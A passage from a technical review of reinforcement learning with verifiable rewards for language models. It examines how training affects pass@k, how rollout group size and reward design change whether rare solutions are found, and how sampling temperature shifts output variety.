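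Raising the evaluation temperature to 1.0 recovered few of the missing solutions. Mixing some of the final model's later layers with their step-50 weights worked better and increased the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2% without lowering pass@1.

Finishing a Countdown solution is easier than finishing a competition problem because only 6 to 10 tokens remain after the opening. When trained models were given a first calculation they no longer produced themselves, they still reached a correct answer in 85% of attempts on GSM8K and 71% on MATH. The models could also solve most of those problems in another way, so they may sometimes have returned to their usual approach. These results show that a model can recover a lost approach, but they don't establish that it can solve problems it no longer solves on its own.

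### Testing whether a crossing is real

If two pass@k curves cross on a graph, that doesn't establish that the trained model is worse at large k. The estimates depend on a limited sample of problems, and neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars at each k can't confirm that the curves really cross. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) instead tests the difference between the two models on the same problems.

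The method computes this difference for each problem at every k and averages over problems. To estimate the uncertainty, it recomputes the average thousands of times, each time giving every problem a random weight that stays the same across all values of k. This gives a 95% confidence band for the whole curve. Yang accepts a crossing only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger one.

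In Yang's samples, the pass@k curves of four trained models that Yue and colleagues used visibly crossed those of their base models, at values of k between 25 and 74. Only one crossing was statistically significant, and only narrowly. It was no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The other crossings could still be real, because a test with 1,000 problems often misses a real loss of one or two points at large k.

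The token limit can also change the result. Base models often write longer answers than trained ones, and an answer that reaches the limit before giving a result counts as wrong. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits. At 8,000 tokens, the base model reached the limit in 30.6% of attempts and the trained model in 12.2%, and their pass@k curves didn't cross. At 16,000 the curves crossed, but within the margin of error. At 32,000 the test confirmed the crossing, so the 8,000-token limit had hidden a real loss in pass@k.

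A limit on response length can also cause a loss in pass@k. On programming problems with a 2,000-token limit, two trained models hit the limit more often than their base model and scored below it at every k. With 8,000 tokens, both had a higher pass@1 than the base model and showed no confirmed loss. The 4,096-token limit that Chen and colleagues used probably doesn't explain their result, since such limits usually lower base models' scores more than trained models' scores.

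For a cleaner comparison, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems that didn't overlap with DeepScaleR's training data and allowed 32,768 tokens per answer. The differences between trained and base models, in percentage points, were:

| Trained model | k = 1 | k = 128 | Confirmed crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes, between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes, between k = 12 and 63 |
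| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

ProRL argued in 2025 that prolonged training on a wide range of tasks expands what a model can solve, but its model still fell behind at large k, despite having the largest gain at k = 1. The two larger models show that the loss isn't universal, but they also had different training data and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

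### What happens on the lost problems

DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed in all 128 attempts on 33 problems that their base model had solved at least once. Judging from the net loss, they solved 12 and 11 problems, respectively, that the base model hadn't. Yang reports that removing the 33 lost problems eliminates each crossing. At k = 128 this has to be true, because only gains remain once the losses are removed. In the more informative control, Yang instead removed the 33 problems that the base model had found hardest among those it solved. The crossings remained, so difficulty alone doesn't determine which problems a model loses.

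Training can have very different effects on problems that the base model solved equally often. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one 105 times and the other never. Yang suggests that the outcome depends on how the base model's wrong answers are distributed. If most of them are the same, training can reinforce that answer, but if they are scattered, no single wrong answer competes strongly with the correct one.

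On the lost problems, a single wrong answer accounted for 51% to 58% of the trained models' attempts, compared with 32% on other hard problems. More than 99% of the attempts ended normally with an answer, so neither the token limit nor formatting caused the failures.

Supplying the beginning of a solution helped much less here than in Countdown. For nine problems that ProRL persistently failed, Yang gave it the beginning of a correct solution from the base model. ProRL never succeeded with up to 128 tokens, and with 4,096 tokens, often nearly the entire solution, it succeeded in only 17.2% of attempts. In one example, it worked out the step needed for the right answer, then expressed doubt about it and returned to its usual wrong answer. Nine problems are too few to generalise from, but they show that a missing opening doesn't explain every loss.

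Yang also trained models from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts on the hard ones. Four GRPO models fell behind the base model at values of k between 178 and 234 and were still 10 to 17 problems behind at k = 4,096. The test confirmed the crossing for one of the four. A model fine-tuned on reference solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and led by 24 problems at k = 4,096.

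These losses are at most 0.6 percentage points, compared with a gain of about 23 points at k = 1. GRPO also reduced the average number of different final answers per problem from 18.2 to about 4. The variety of answers can therefore fall sharply with only a small loss in pass@k, because many of the answers that disappear are wrong.

### Training that raises pass@k

The largest gains at high k occur when the starting model has barely learned the task. In *AuxSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write formal specifications of programs in the proof language Lean. After supervised fine-tuning, a 27-billion-parameter model met all the requirements in 18.7% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 65.7%. The model's pass@8 after reinforcement learning was 88.2%, higher than its pass@256 of 85.7% before. Since pass@k can't fall as k increases, the model did better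 after reinforcement learning at every k from 8 to 256.

Given 256 attempts at each of the 300 test problems, the trained model solved 33 that the starting model missed, and the starting model solved 1 that the trained model missed. Sharpening alone would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result, because the starting model should have found most of those 33 solutions with enough attempts.

The reward may have helped. Wang and colleagues gave partial credit for outputs that compiled or passed some of the checks. In 37% of the groups for this task, no output met all the requirements, but the partial credits still differed in most groups, so the model could learn from them. During training, the model also tried to repair its failed outputs using compiler feedback. The comparison with the starting model doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the repair attempts.

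A weak starting model can also make the gain look larger than it is. Yang found that one 1.5-billion-parameter RLVR model stayed far ahead of its base model up to k = 128, but the base model had failed to finish 78% of its answers within the limit. The early gains in Countdown were similar because the model was partly learning how to present an answer. Such gains are useful, but they don't show that the model has learned new ways of reasoning.

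Earlier training may also protect variety. Zhou and Li measured OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers used supervised fine-tuning and DPO before RLVR. Between the supervised and final versions, pass@1 rose from 44.7% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.1% to 82.8%, while the variety of first calculations fell only slightly. The two versions' pass@k curves could still cross above k = 64.

Another approach is to weight correct answers unequally in the update. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compares each answer's probability with its probability under a periodically updated reference model. Among correct answers, the method gives more weight to those that have gained less probability, which counteracts the tendency to reinforce the most common solution.

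They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a single answer from the trained model can earn nearly as much reward on average as the best of K answers from the starting model. If the reward is pass/fail and the trained model fully matched that best-of-K reward, its pass@1 would equal the starting model's pass@K, so it would match or beat the starting model at every k up to K. The guarantee doesn't rule out the starting model having a higher pass@k when k is larger than K.

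### When to expect a loss and how to test for it

Reinforcement learning is most likely to lower pass@k when the starting model already knows the task and solves many problems only occasionally. Small groups and a pass/fail reward then leave most of those problems without a signal, and repeated passes through easier problems give the model time to drift away from the rare solutions. A drop is less likely when the starting model mainly lacks the right format, when partial credit distinguishes between failed attempts, or when training includes solutions from other sources. The different outcomes in Yang's comparison show that none of these conditions is decisive.

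To test whether reinforcement learning lowered pass@k, developers need to compare the trained model with the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, because using the original base model or a later checkpoint as the baseline can change the result. They should give both models the same problems, the same sampler and a token limit that few answers reach, and report how often each model reaches that limit so readers can tell whether it could have affected the comparison. A second evaluation without top-p truncation can show whether a solution is missing because it has become rare or because the sampler excluded it.

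Adding problems is usually a better way to detect a loss than adding attempts per problem. Yang estimated the chance of detecting DeepScaleR's loss with about a million answers in total, using a strict significance threshold. The chance was 88% with 4,000 problems and 128 answers per problem from each model, but only 49% with 1,000 problems and 512 answers per problem from each model.

The number of attempts still has to reach the largest k of interest. A problem that the model solves in 0.1% of attempts has a 98% chance of being solved at least once in 4,096 attempts, while one it solves in 0.001% of attempts has only a 4% chance. Both usually go unsolved in 256 attempts, so a test of that size is too small to distinguish them.

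Problems that appear lost also need a fresh set of samples. In an earlier test with a 16,000-token limit, Yang found 22 problems that ProRL's base model had solved and ProRL hadn't. After 4,352 attempts on each, ProRL had solved nine of them at least once but had never solved the other 13.

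## Does sampling more candidates during training widen what a model learns?

Sampling more candidates per prompt (a larger N) makes it more likely that one of them contains a rare solution. Over a whole training run, this gives rare solutions more chances to earn a reward if the developers keep the same prompts and draw more samples in total. But if the total stays fixed, a larger N means fewer prompts, and the model may learn less.

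### A puzzle with a rare correct move

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a text game simple enough to calculate the best move. An obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the exit of a room, and two tools, such as a key and a hammer, lie beside it. For 95% of chests, the key works four times in five and the hammer never works. For the other 5%, the lock has changed and only the hammer works. When the key fails, the game gives the same message, "nothing", for both kinds of chest.

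After the key has failed k times, the probability that the lock has changed is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k). That is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. On the last try, the hammer is the better choice once this probability exceeds 4/9, or about 44%. The best player therefore tries the key twice and then switches.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million written-out games, which let them control how often a model had seen the switch. In some versions, nearly all the games came from a player who kept using the key until it had failed four times. The switch's share of decisions after two failures in the training games ranged from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000. The researchers then trained each model with GRPO at T = 1, without dividing by the standard deviation, and rewarded it for leaving the room within a step limit.

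In 191 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools either on all nine types of obstacle tested (53 runs) or on none of them (138 runs). In the other 19, it learned to switch on only some. In one successful run, the model never tried switching on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failure. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same internal mechanism for every obstacle, so a success on one helps with all the others, but they didn't examine the models' internals to check.

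When the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 decisions in the training games, none of the 90 runs learned it. Reinforcement learning even cut the starting model's small probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

### Counting successful groups

One number, which the researchers calculated before training, predicted which runs would learn the switch. Let qᵢ be the probability that the starting model, in a single attempt at problem i, switches in time and wins. If a run presents each problem r times, with N attempts each time, the expected number of successful groups is

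D = Σᵢ r [1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N]

This adds up the chance of discovery over every group in the run. A curve fitted to 400 runs gives the probability of learning the switch:

P = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D))

About 10 expected successful groups give a run a one-in-ten chance, 35 give it even odds, and 80 give it a nine-in-ten chance.

The count explains why runs with larger groups learned the switch less often. With the most common version of the switch and a budget of 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned it with groups of 4, and 9 of 10 with groups of 16. Only 3 of 10 did with groups of 64, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

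Suppose that switching wins in 1% of attempts at the problems with a changed lock, which make up 5% of the total. With groups of 4, the budget covers 25,600 problems, and 1,280 of them have a changed lock. Each of those groups has a 3.9% chance of containing a winning switch, so the run can expect about 50 successful groups. With groups of 256, the budget covers only 400 problems, and 20 have a changed lock. Each group now has a 92% chance, but that makes only about 18 successful groups. The last column shows what happens if the developers keep all 25,600 problems and let the number of attempts grow:

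| N | Successful groups, 102,400 attempts | Predicted chance of learning the switch | Successful groups, 25,600 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 69% | 50 |
| 16 | 48 | 66% | 190 |
| 64 | 38 | 53% | 607 |
| 256 | 18 | 23% | 1,182 |

With the budget fixed, the expected number of winning switches is 51 at every group size, but larger groups concentrate them on fewer problems. With groups of 256, at most 20 groups can succeed, however common the switch is. If the number of problems is fixed instead, a larger N always raises the number of successful groups, though 64 times the sampling produces only 23 times as many.

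It is less clear why a second success in the same group adds so little. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues reason that one success already points the group's update towards the hammer. But in their version of GRPO, two successes in a group of 256 have a total advantage of 1.98, against 1.00 for one, so the second should add almost as much to the update as the first. Large groups may be at a disadvantage because their successes fall in a few of the run's 200 updates, and both the optimiser and gradient clipping limit how far one update can move the model. The count still predicted the outcome best when the researchers removed either limit on its own.

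### More budget, repeated problems and fresh starts

With more sampling, models learned a switch that no earlier run had learned. For the version shown in 1 of 232 decisions, the researchers ran ten models with four times the original budget and ten with eight times, using groups of 4. Fifteen of the 20 runs learned the switch, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. A switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget for even odds of being learned.

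Repeating problems also helps, because each repeat is a new group. With groups of 256, showing the same 400 problems eight times raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 10 to all 10, but required eight times as many samples. In another test with the number of groups held fixed, six of 10 runs succeeded when every problem was new, and all 10 succeeded when each problem appeared 32 times. The count predicted about six successes in both cases. It underestimates the value of repetition because practice on a problem raises qᵢ during the run.

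Restarting from the original model had the opposite effect, because each restart erased progress that had not yet become visible. One long run learned the switch for 9 of 10 random seeds, while eight short runs with the same total budget learned it at least once for only 3 of 10.

Language models can also train on repeated problems without much harm, up to a point. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, held the total number of training examples fixed and drew them from smaller and smaller sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy didn't fall noticeably when each problem appeared 25 times, but the model overfitted when each appeared 100 times. They measured the average success rate, which may not reveal a loss of coverage like the one in the overtraining experiment described earlier.

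The thresholds of 10, 35 and 80 apply only to this game and this training method. Runs needed two to three times as many successful groups with a lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser, and about one and a half times as many with a strong KL penalty. Model size made no detectable difference, but the largest model had only 85 million parameters. The game has a vocabulary of 108 tokens and a single kind of rare move. Every run sampled at T = 1, so the effect of temperature wasn't tested. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tried OLMo-3-7B, a model with ordinary pretraining. It won only 60% of the normal games, mostly because it gave invalid commands, so they couldn't train it on the game or test the count.

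### Sweeps of N on language models

Studies of larger models mostly report the success rate of a single answer, so they give only indirect evidence about coverage. They show the same difference between a fixed and a growing budget. Tan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 candidates. Groups of 32 gave the lowest error rate on held-out mathematics problems when models trained on the same number of distinct problems. When models used the same amount of computation, small groups did best on a small budget and larger ones on a large budget. Tan and colleagues attribute this to steadier estimates of the advantage, but didn't measure whether larger groups found rarer solutions.

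Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, compared both kinds of budget on models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They first kept 32 prompts in each update and let the amount of sampling grow. Pass@1 on test problems rose as follows:

| Model and dataset | N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 48% | 56% | 65% |
| LLaMA, GSM8K | 56% | 64% | 63% |
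| OLMo, GSM8K | 65% | 71% | 73% |
| Qwen, MATH | 30% | 34% | 37% |
| LLaMA, MATH | 31% | 33% | 37% |
| OLMo, MATH | 19% | 21% | 23% |

Increasing the number of rollouts from 8 to 64 changed test accuracy by between −1 and +9 points. The gains on the training problems were larger. LLaMA's accuracy on the MATH training set rose from 63% to 77%, while its test accuracy rose by only 4 points, so much of the benefit of the extra rollouts didn't carry over to new problems.

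Xie and colleagues then fixed the budget at 256 rollouts per update and varied how they divided it among prompts. Eight rollouts for each of 32 prompts was the best division or close to it for every model and dataset, and it beat one rollout for each of 256 prompts by 1 to 16 points. Group sizes in the middle of the range may work best because very small groups give a poor baseline for comparison and very large ones leave too few prompts.

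The largest gain comes from a study at Meta, but it is hard to interpret. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models to decide whether posts and accounts broke a policy. On one task, the score rose from 0.17 with 8 rollouts to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. On another, it rose from 0.53 to 0.64 over the same range. Liu and colleagues don't name the metric for this comparison or say whether the total budget stayed fixed. On the first task, a larger batch alone raised recall at 90% precision from 0.18 to 0.81, so some of the gain from more rollouts may come from having more samples in each update. A yes-or-no decision is also a poor test of coverage, because a few random guesses will usually include the right answer.

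Two experiments described earlier did measure pass@k, though neither used reinforcement learning. A larger pool of independent samples raised pass@k by less than three points at best in Qin and colleagues' plain preference training and Gurung and colleagues' fine-tuning.

### Why extra rollouts can cancel out

GRPO has a further source of diminishing returns. The advantages in a group add up to zero. If sᵢ is the gradient that would make candidate i more probable, and s̄ is the group's average gradient, then

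(1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ sᵢ = (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)

The part of the gradient that all candidates share cancels out, so another candidate strengthens the update only to the extent that its gradient differs from the average. *SALT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured these gradients during training and found that most lay along a few shared directions. Two differently worded answers can still change the model's parameters in nearly the same way.

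Researchers varied the group size from 2 to 256 at a fixed rollout budget, using GRPO and DAPO, a modified version of GRPO. Both methods showed diminishing returns as groups grew. Cancellation between the samples' contributions to an update doesn't by itself prove that the rollouts were wasted, because extra samples can improve the update by making its direction less noisy, even if they don't make it stronger.

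Better evidence comes from changing how training uses the same rollouts. Chang and colleagues' method, SALT, estimates which gradient directions dominate a batch and, when cancellation is severe, gives more weight to successful candidates outside them. It improved on both methods at every group size, and the gains were larger in larger groups. In the main experiments, with groups of 8, it raised average accuracy by about 2.4 points and added about 8% to training time.

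SALT also improved pass@8. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model had a pass@8 of 78.0% before training, 77.3% after GRPO on MATH and 80.4% after GRPO with SALT. With only 30 problems, the small drop under GRPO means little. The model's average pass@8 over five benchmarks was 88.1% with SALT and 85.8% with GRPO alone. Both training methods used groups of 8, so these results show the effect of reweighting but not of group size.

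### Larger N lets in more lucky guesses

A rare success is useful only if the verifier is right to accept it. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with four rounds of DPO. For each problem, they sampled N attempts and paired one that the verifier accepted with one that it rejected. With N = 16, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth. They attribute the drop to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

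The researchers had grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one accepted and one rejected solution. Human experts then rechecked a sample of the accepted solutions. For problems that took two attempts, 28% of the accepted solutions were wrong. The share rose to 35% for problems that took three or four attempts, and to 49% for those that took five to eight. Error rates were lower when two language models judged the solutions, but the trend was the same.

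Bayes' rule predicts this pattern. If a fraction α of a model's attempts are sound and the verifier also accepts a fraction ε of the unsound ones, the share of accepted solutions that are unsound is

(1 − α)ε / [α + (1 − α)ε]

With ε = 5%, the share of accepted solutions that are lucky guesses is about 5% when half of the attempts are sound, 49% when one in 20 is, and 83% when one in 100 is. A larger N brings in harder problems, as intended, but more of the accepted solutions to those problems are lucky guesses. The accepted solutions to any given problem don't become less reliable as N grows.

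It is less certain that lucky guesses caused the decline. The run with N = 16 also trained on about three times as many pairs as the run with N = 2, which finished at 21.7%. When Rao and colleagues limited every run to 5,000 pairs, accuracy was between 21.3% and 21.4% for every N from 2 to 16. They describe a drop at N = 16 in that comparison, but their table doesn't show one. On Qwen3-4B, N = 16 gave the highest score, 57.8%, compared with 56.7% for N = 2.

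They also replaced 20% of the answers in the key with 0. With N = 16, the model found a solution that matched the false answer 28.1% of the time, compared with 4.3% for N = 2. But after four rounds the N = 16 model still scored 19.1%, while the N = 2 model had fallen to 12.7%. Sampling only two candidates produced fewer false successes, but also only about a quarter as many training pairs.

Rao and colleagues' method, PACE, samples two attempts. If both fail, it shows the model one of the failures and the correct answer and asks for a corrected solution, much as STaR did with hints. It keeps the correction only if the model can reach the same answer again from the reasoning alone. Llama trained with PACE scored 22.2%, with about a fifth of the processing time of N = 16. It beat plain N = 2 by half a point, which is no larger than the variation between runs.

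### Giving hard prompts more rollouts

Developers can move rollouts to the prompts that need them instead of raising N for every prompt. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 10%, and each gets eight rollouts. GRPO can learn from a problem only if its group of rollouts includes both successes and failures. The chance of that is 99% for the first problem and 57% for the second. If the first gets four rollouts and the second twelve, the chances become 88% and 72%, a small gain overall. But if the model solves the second problem in only 1% of attempts, the same move raises its chance from 8% to 11%, which doesn't make up for the loss on the first, because solutions that rare need far more than four extra rollouts.

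Moradi Kalarde and colleagues allocate rollouts one at a time, using the results so far. They start by treating all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so after s successes in n attempts at a question, they estimate its success rate as (s + 1)/(n + 2). A table computed before training then gives the next question to sample, until the batch has used as many rollouts as ordinary GRPO. In the preferred version, the aim is to maximize the lowest reward variance in the batch, so that no question goes without a signal.

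The method improved test accuracy in all 42 comparisons, which covered four models, four datasets and three variants of GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH rose from 42.6% to 48.6%. The gains tended to be larger when the questions varied more in difficulty.

The researchers also tried to maximise the number of questions with at least one correct answer, which is nearly the same as counting successful groups. This did worse than the variance target in 10 of 14 comparisons. A model may need more successful groups to learn a rare move, but average accuracy also depends on other things. The study didn't report pass@k, so it doesn't show whether the extra rollouts preserved or added rare solutions. The table also grows exponentially with the number of questions that share a budget, so the method is hard to apply directly to large batches.

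Choosing the prompts can also reduce sampling. Liu and colleagues sampled six answers for each moderation example and kept only the 61 examples on which the answers disagreed. A model trained on these scored 0.88 on F1, which combines precision and recall, compared with 0.87 for one trained on all 677. But this approach discards every example on which all six attempts failed, so it can't help a model learn a solution it rarely finds.

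### Rewarding a group for one success

Pass@k training keeps N the same and changes what earns the reward. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, describe how it derives each rollout's advantage from the probabilities of drawing correct and incorrect rollouts in a group. Imagine taking every possible set of k rollouts from the N available and giving a set a reward of 1 if it contains at least one correct answer. If m of the N rollouts are wrong, the average reward over all sets is

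R = 1 − C(m, k) / C(N, k)

This is the standard estimate of pass@k. Because each set scores 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(R(1 − R)). A rollout's advantage is the average advantage of all the sets that include it. Any set with a correct rollout earns the reward, so

A_correct = (1 − R) / σ

A set that includes a given wrong rollout fails only if the other k − 1 are wrong too, which gives

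A_wrong = [1 − R − C(m − 1, k − 1) / C(N − 1, k − 1)] / σ

The table compares these advantages with those of ordinary GRPO for N = 8 and k = 4:

| Correct rollouts | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | Pass@4, correct | Pass@4, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.52 | −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 0 | 0 |

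In GRPO with eight rollouts per problem, a group with four successes has a larger total positive advantage than a group with one, 4.00 against 2.65. With the pass@4 reward, the group with one success has the larger total, 1.00 against 0.48. Once five of the eight rollouts are correct, every set of four includes a success, so the problem stops affecting the update. The pass@4 reward therefore counters the tendency to keep training on problems that the model already solves.

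Pass@k training doesn't help the model find its first correct answer. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are still zero, so the chance of discovery depends on N, T and the starting model as before. All correct answers in a group also get the same reward, so a correct answer that uses a new approach is reinforced no more than one that repeats the usual approach.

The shift towards rare successes makes reliable labels more important. Li and colleagues applied pass@k training without an answer key, using the model's most common answer as the label. With these labels, ordinary training severely reduced pass@k, and the pass@k reward only partly reversed the drop. Answer lengths also became more uniform, with a standard deviation of 400 to 650 tokens, compared with 800 to 1,500 when the same reward used true labels.

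They trace the failure to problems on which the samples disagree. Pass@k training relies on these problems for exploration, but the majority answer is least reliable there. They therefore have the model check the candidate answers when agreement is low, and they reward answers of unusual length only when agreement is high. Compared with ordinary training on majority labels, this raised pass@16 by 18.7 points and pass@1 by 9.8 points on average across six benchmarks.

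## What does the sampling temperature used in training change?

Sampling temperature changes which answers a model draws. Unlike the candidate count, it can also make the model's output more or less varied regardless of which answers the verifier accepts. This happens when the model samples at one temperature and the training step computes probabilities at another. Both effects depend on how concentrated the model's output distribution already is, so a temperature that suits the first round may not suit the fourth.

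### Why the best temperature drifts

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) reported an early sign of this drift. Huang, Gu and colleagues drew 32 solutions per question from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, took the most common answer as the label, and fine-tuned the model on the solutions that reached it. Before training, they used T = 0.7 for majority voting at test time, a value from earlier work. After training, they tried 0.7, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 on GSM8K and on DROP, a reading comprehension test, and 1.2 worked best on both. They think training had reduced the model's entropy.

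Some of this shift is expected because the training solutions came from the original model at T = 0.7. A model that copied them exactly would produce the same distribution at T = 1. Keeping only the majority solutions narrows the distribution further, which could push the best temperature above 1. The shift suggests that the model had sharpened, but because these are evaluation temperatures, it doesn't show which temperature would have given the best training data for a second round.

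In *B-STaR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tracked the sharpening over nine rounds of training Mistral-7B on MATH, with 32 candidates per question at a fixed temperature of 1.0. The share of distinct equations among correct solutions fell steeply. The chance of finding several different correct solutions to a question rose at first and then fell, and pass@k ended close to that of a model trained only on human-written solutions. When they added a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, the variety of equations stopped falling, so the selection rule matters as well as the temperature.

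Their method, B-STaR, chooses the temperature again in every round. Before sampling the full training set, it tries different settings on a small subset of questions. Each setting combines a temperature with a reward threshold that candidates must exceed. For each question, a "balance score" measures two things:

- how many good answers pass the threshold
- what share of the answers that pass are good

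Raising the sampling temperature can add correct answers that the model rarely gives, and raising the threshold can remove the wrong answers that come with them. If only two answers are kept, the model has little to learn from even if both are correct. Keeping all 64 candidates when 16 are correct provides more correct answers, but three quarters of the training examples are then wrong. Each round generates its data with the setting that has the highest average score.

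B-STaR beat several methods with fixed settings on mathematics, programming and science questions, and its pass@32 kept improving. But it adjusts the threshold and the temperature together, so the result doesn't show how much the temperature contributed. Ishibashi and colleagues instead lowered the temperature on a fixed schedule. If training is already sharpening the model, lowering the temperature makes its samples even less varied.

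*Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) adapts the temperature during reinforcement learning without drawing extra samples. After each batch, the method computes how likely every rollout would have been at each of several candidate temperatures. It then raises the probability of choosing temperatures that favour high-reward rollouts over low-reward ones, using a moving average to smooth the changes. The calculation uses only rollouts the model has already produced, so it can't account for solutions that a temperature might produce but the model hasn't yet found.

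### When the sampling and training temperatures differ

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Can Help Itself*, analysed the mismatch in its simplest form, where a model trains on its own answers with no verifier. Let b be the probabilities of the next token at the sampling temperature Tₛ, and p the model's probabilities at the training temperature Tₜ. The average update moves the logits in the direction

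(b − p) / Tₜ

When the two temperatures are equal, b and p are the same at the start of a round, and the average update is zero. When sampling is colder, common tokens appear more often than the model's probabilities imply, so training raises their probability. Hotter sampling has the opposite effect.

For example, suppose a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. The second token makes up 4.2% of the samples at T = 0.7 and 13.8% at T = 1.2. Training on these samples at T = 1 moves its probability from 10% towards 4.2% or 13.8%, respectively. If training fitted every next-token distribution exactly, the new logits would be the old ones multiplied by Tₜ/Tₛ, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. This would be equivalent to changing the original model's decoding temperature.

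Real training did more than that. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one unfiltered answer per question, raising the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1 over the first two of three epochs while keeping the training temperature at 1. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, at its best decoding temperature | 22.7% | 47.3% | 61.0% |
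| Trained, sampling at 1 throughout | 19.3% | 50.1% | 64.3% |
| Trained, sampling from 0.6 up to 1 | 39.5% | 57.7% | 67.9% |

The cold start raised pass@1 by 20 points over sampling at a constant temperature of 1, and pass@32 rose too. No decoding temperature gave the original model comparable results. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's shared parameters, since strengthening a preference in one context also changes predictions in others. They compared the two models on the same 240 partial answers and found that the most probable next token differed in seven cases. Changing the temperature alone can't change which token is most probable.

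Some of the gain came from finishing answers properly. When both models answered training questions at T = 0.3, the share of responses with an extractable answer rose from 81% to 95%, and the share of correct responses rose from 37% to 49%, so accuracy among responses with an extractable answer rose only from about 46% to 52%.

The gains also varied widely between models. Of nine starting models, only two clearly improved on the average of the three pass@k measures. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 5.0 points on pass@1 but lost 2.6 on pass@32, as one would expect if cooling mainly raised the probability of outputs that were already likely. On the same training questions, GRPO with a verifier and eight rollouts per question did better on all three models the researchers compared.

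There is much less evidence about training on samples drawn at high temperatures. In a programming experiment, the researchers started above T = 1 and lowered the temperature towards it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved by 1.3 points on a combined score and by 1.2 in a repeat, but longer runs made it worse. The model, task and measure all differed from those in the mathematics experiment, so the two results don't show whether higher or lower temperatures are better.

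### Correct and wrong answers move entropy in opposite directions

With a verifier, the effect of a hot sample depends on whether training rewards it or penalises it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, separated the two cases while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. To the usual 4,096 rollouts per update they added 64 from a hotter or colder sampler, and used either only the correct extra answers or only the wrong ones:

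| Extra samples | Correct answers, rewarded | Wrong answers, penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | Entropy rises, reward holds up | Entropy falls faster than in plain GRPO |
| Cold | Entropy falls faster | Entropy rises, but reward collapses |

The direction b − p explains the pattern. High-temperature samples contain more rare tokens than the model would normally produce. Rewarding these samples makes the rare tokens more common, while penalising the samples pushes the model back towards its usual choices. Low-temperature samples consist mostly of those usual choices. Rewarding them sharpens the model's distribution further, while penalising them spreads it out. The model then avoids its usual choices, many of which it needs to solve problems.

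When Wang and colleagues changed the temperature for all rollouts at once, entropy still fell throughout training, and its speed differed only slightly between temperatures. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so if correct and wrong answers contained rare tokens equally often, the effects of rewarding and penalising those tokens would cancel out. But at high temperatures, wrong answers probably contain more rare tokens than correct ones, since those tokens are often what made them wrong. Penalising them would reduce variety. Raising the temperature therefore makes that round's samples more varied, but doesn't necessarily keep the model varied.

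The paper also proves part of the pattern for a simplified model with separate parameters for each choice. If training on correct answers lowers entropy at T = 1, sampling at a slightly higher temperature reduces that drop. The theorem doesn't cover penalties for wrong answers, so the evidence for that half of the table is experimental.

SCOPE-RL, the resulting method, uses extra correct answers to hold entropy near a target H₀. When the current entropy is H, it draws these answers at

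T = 1 + H₀ − H

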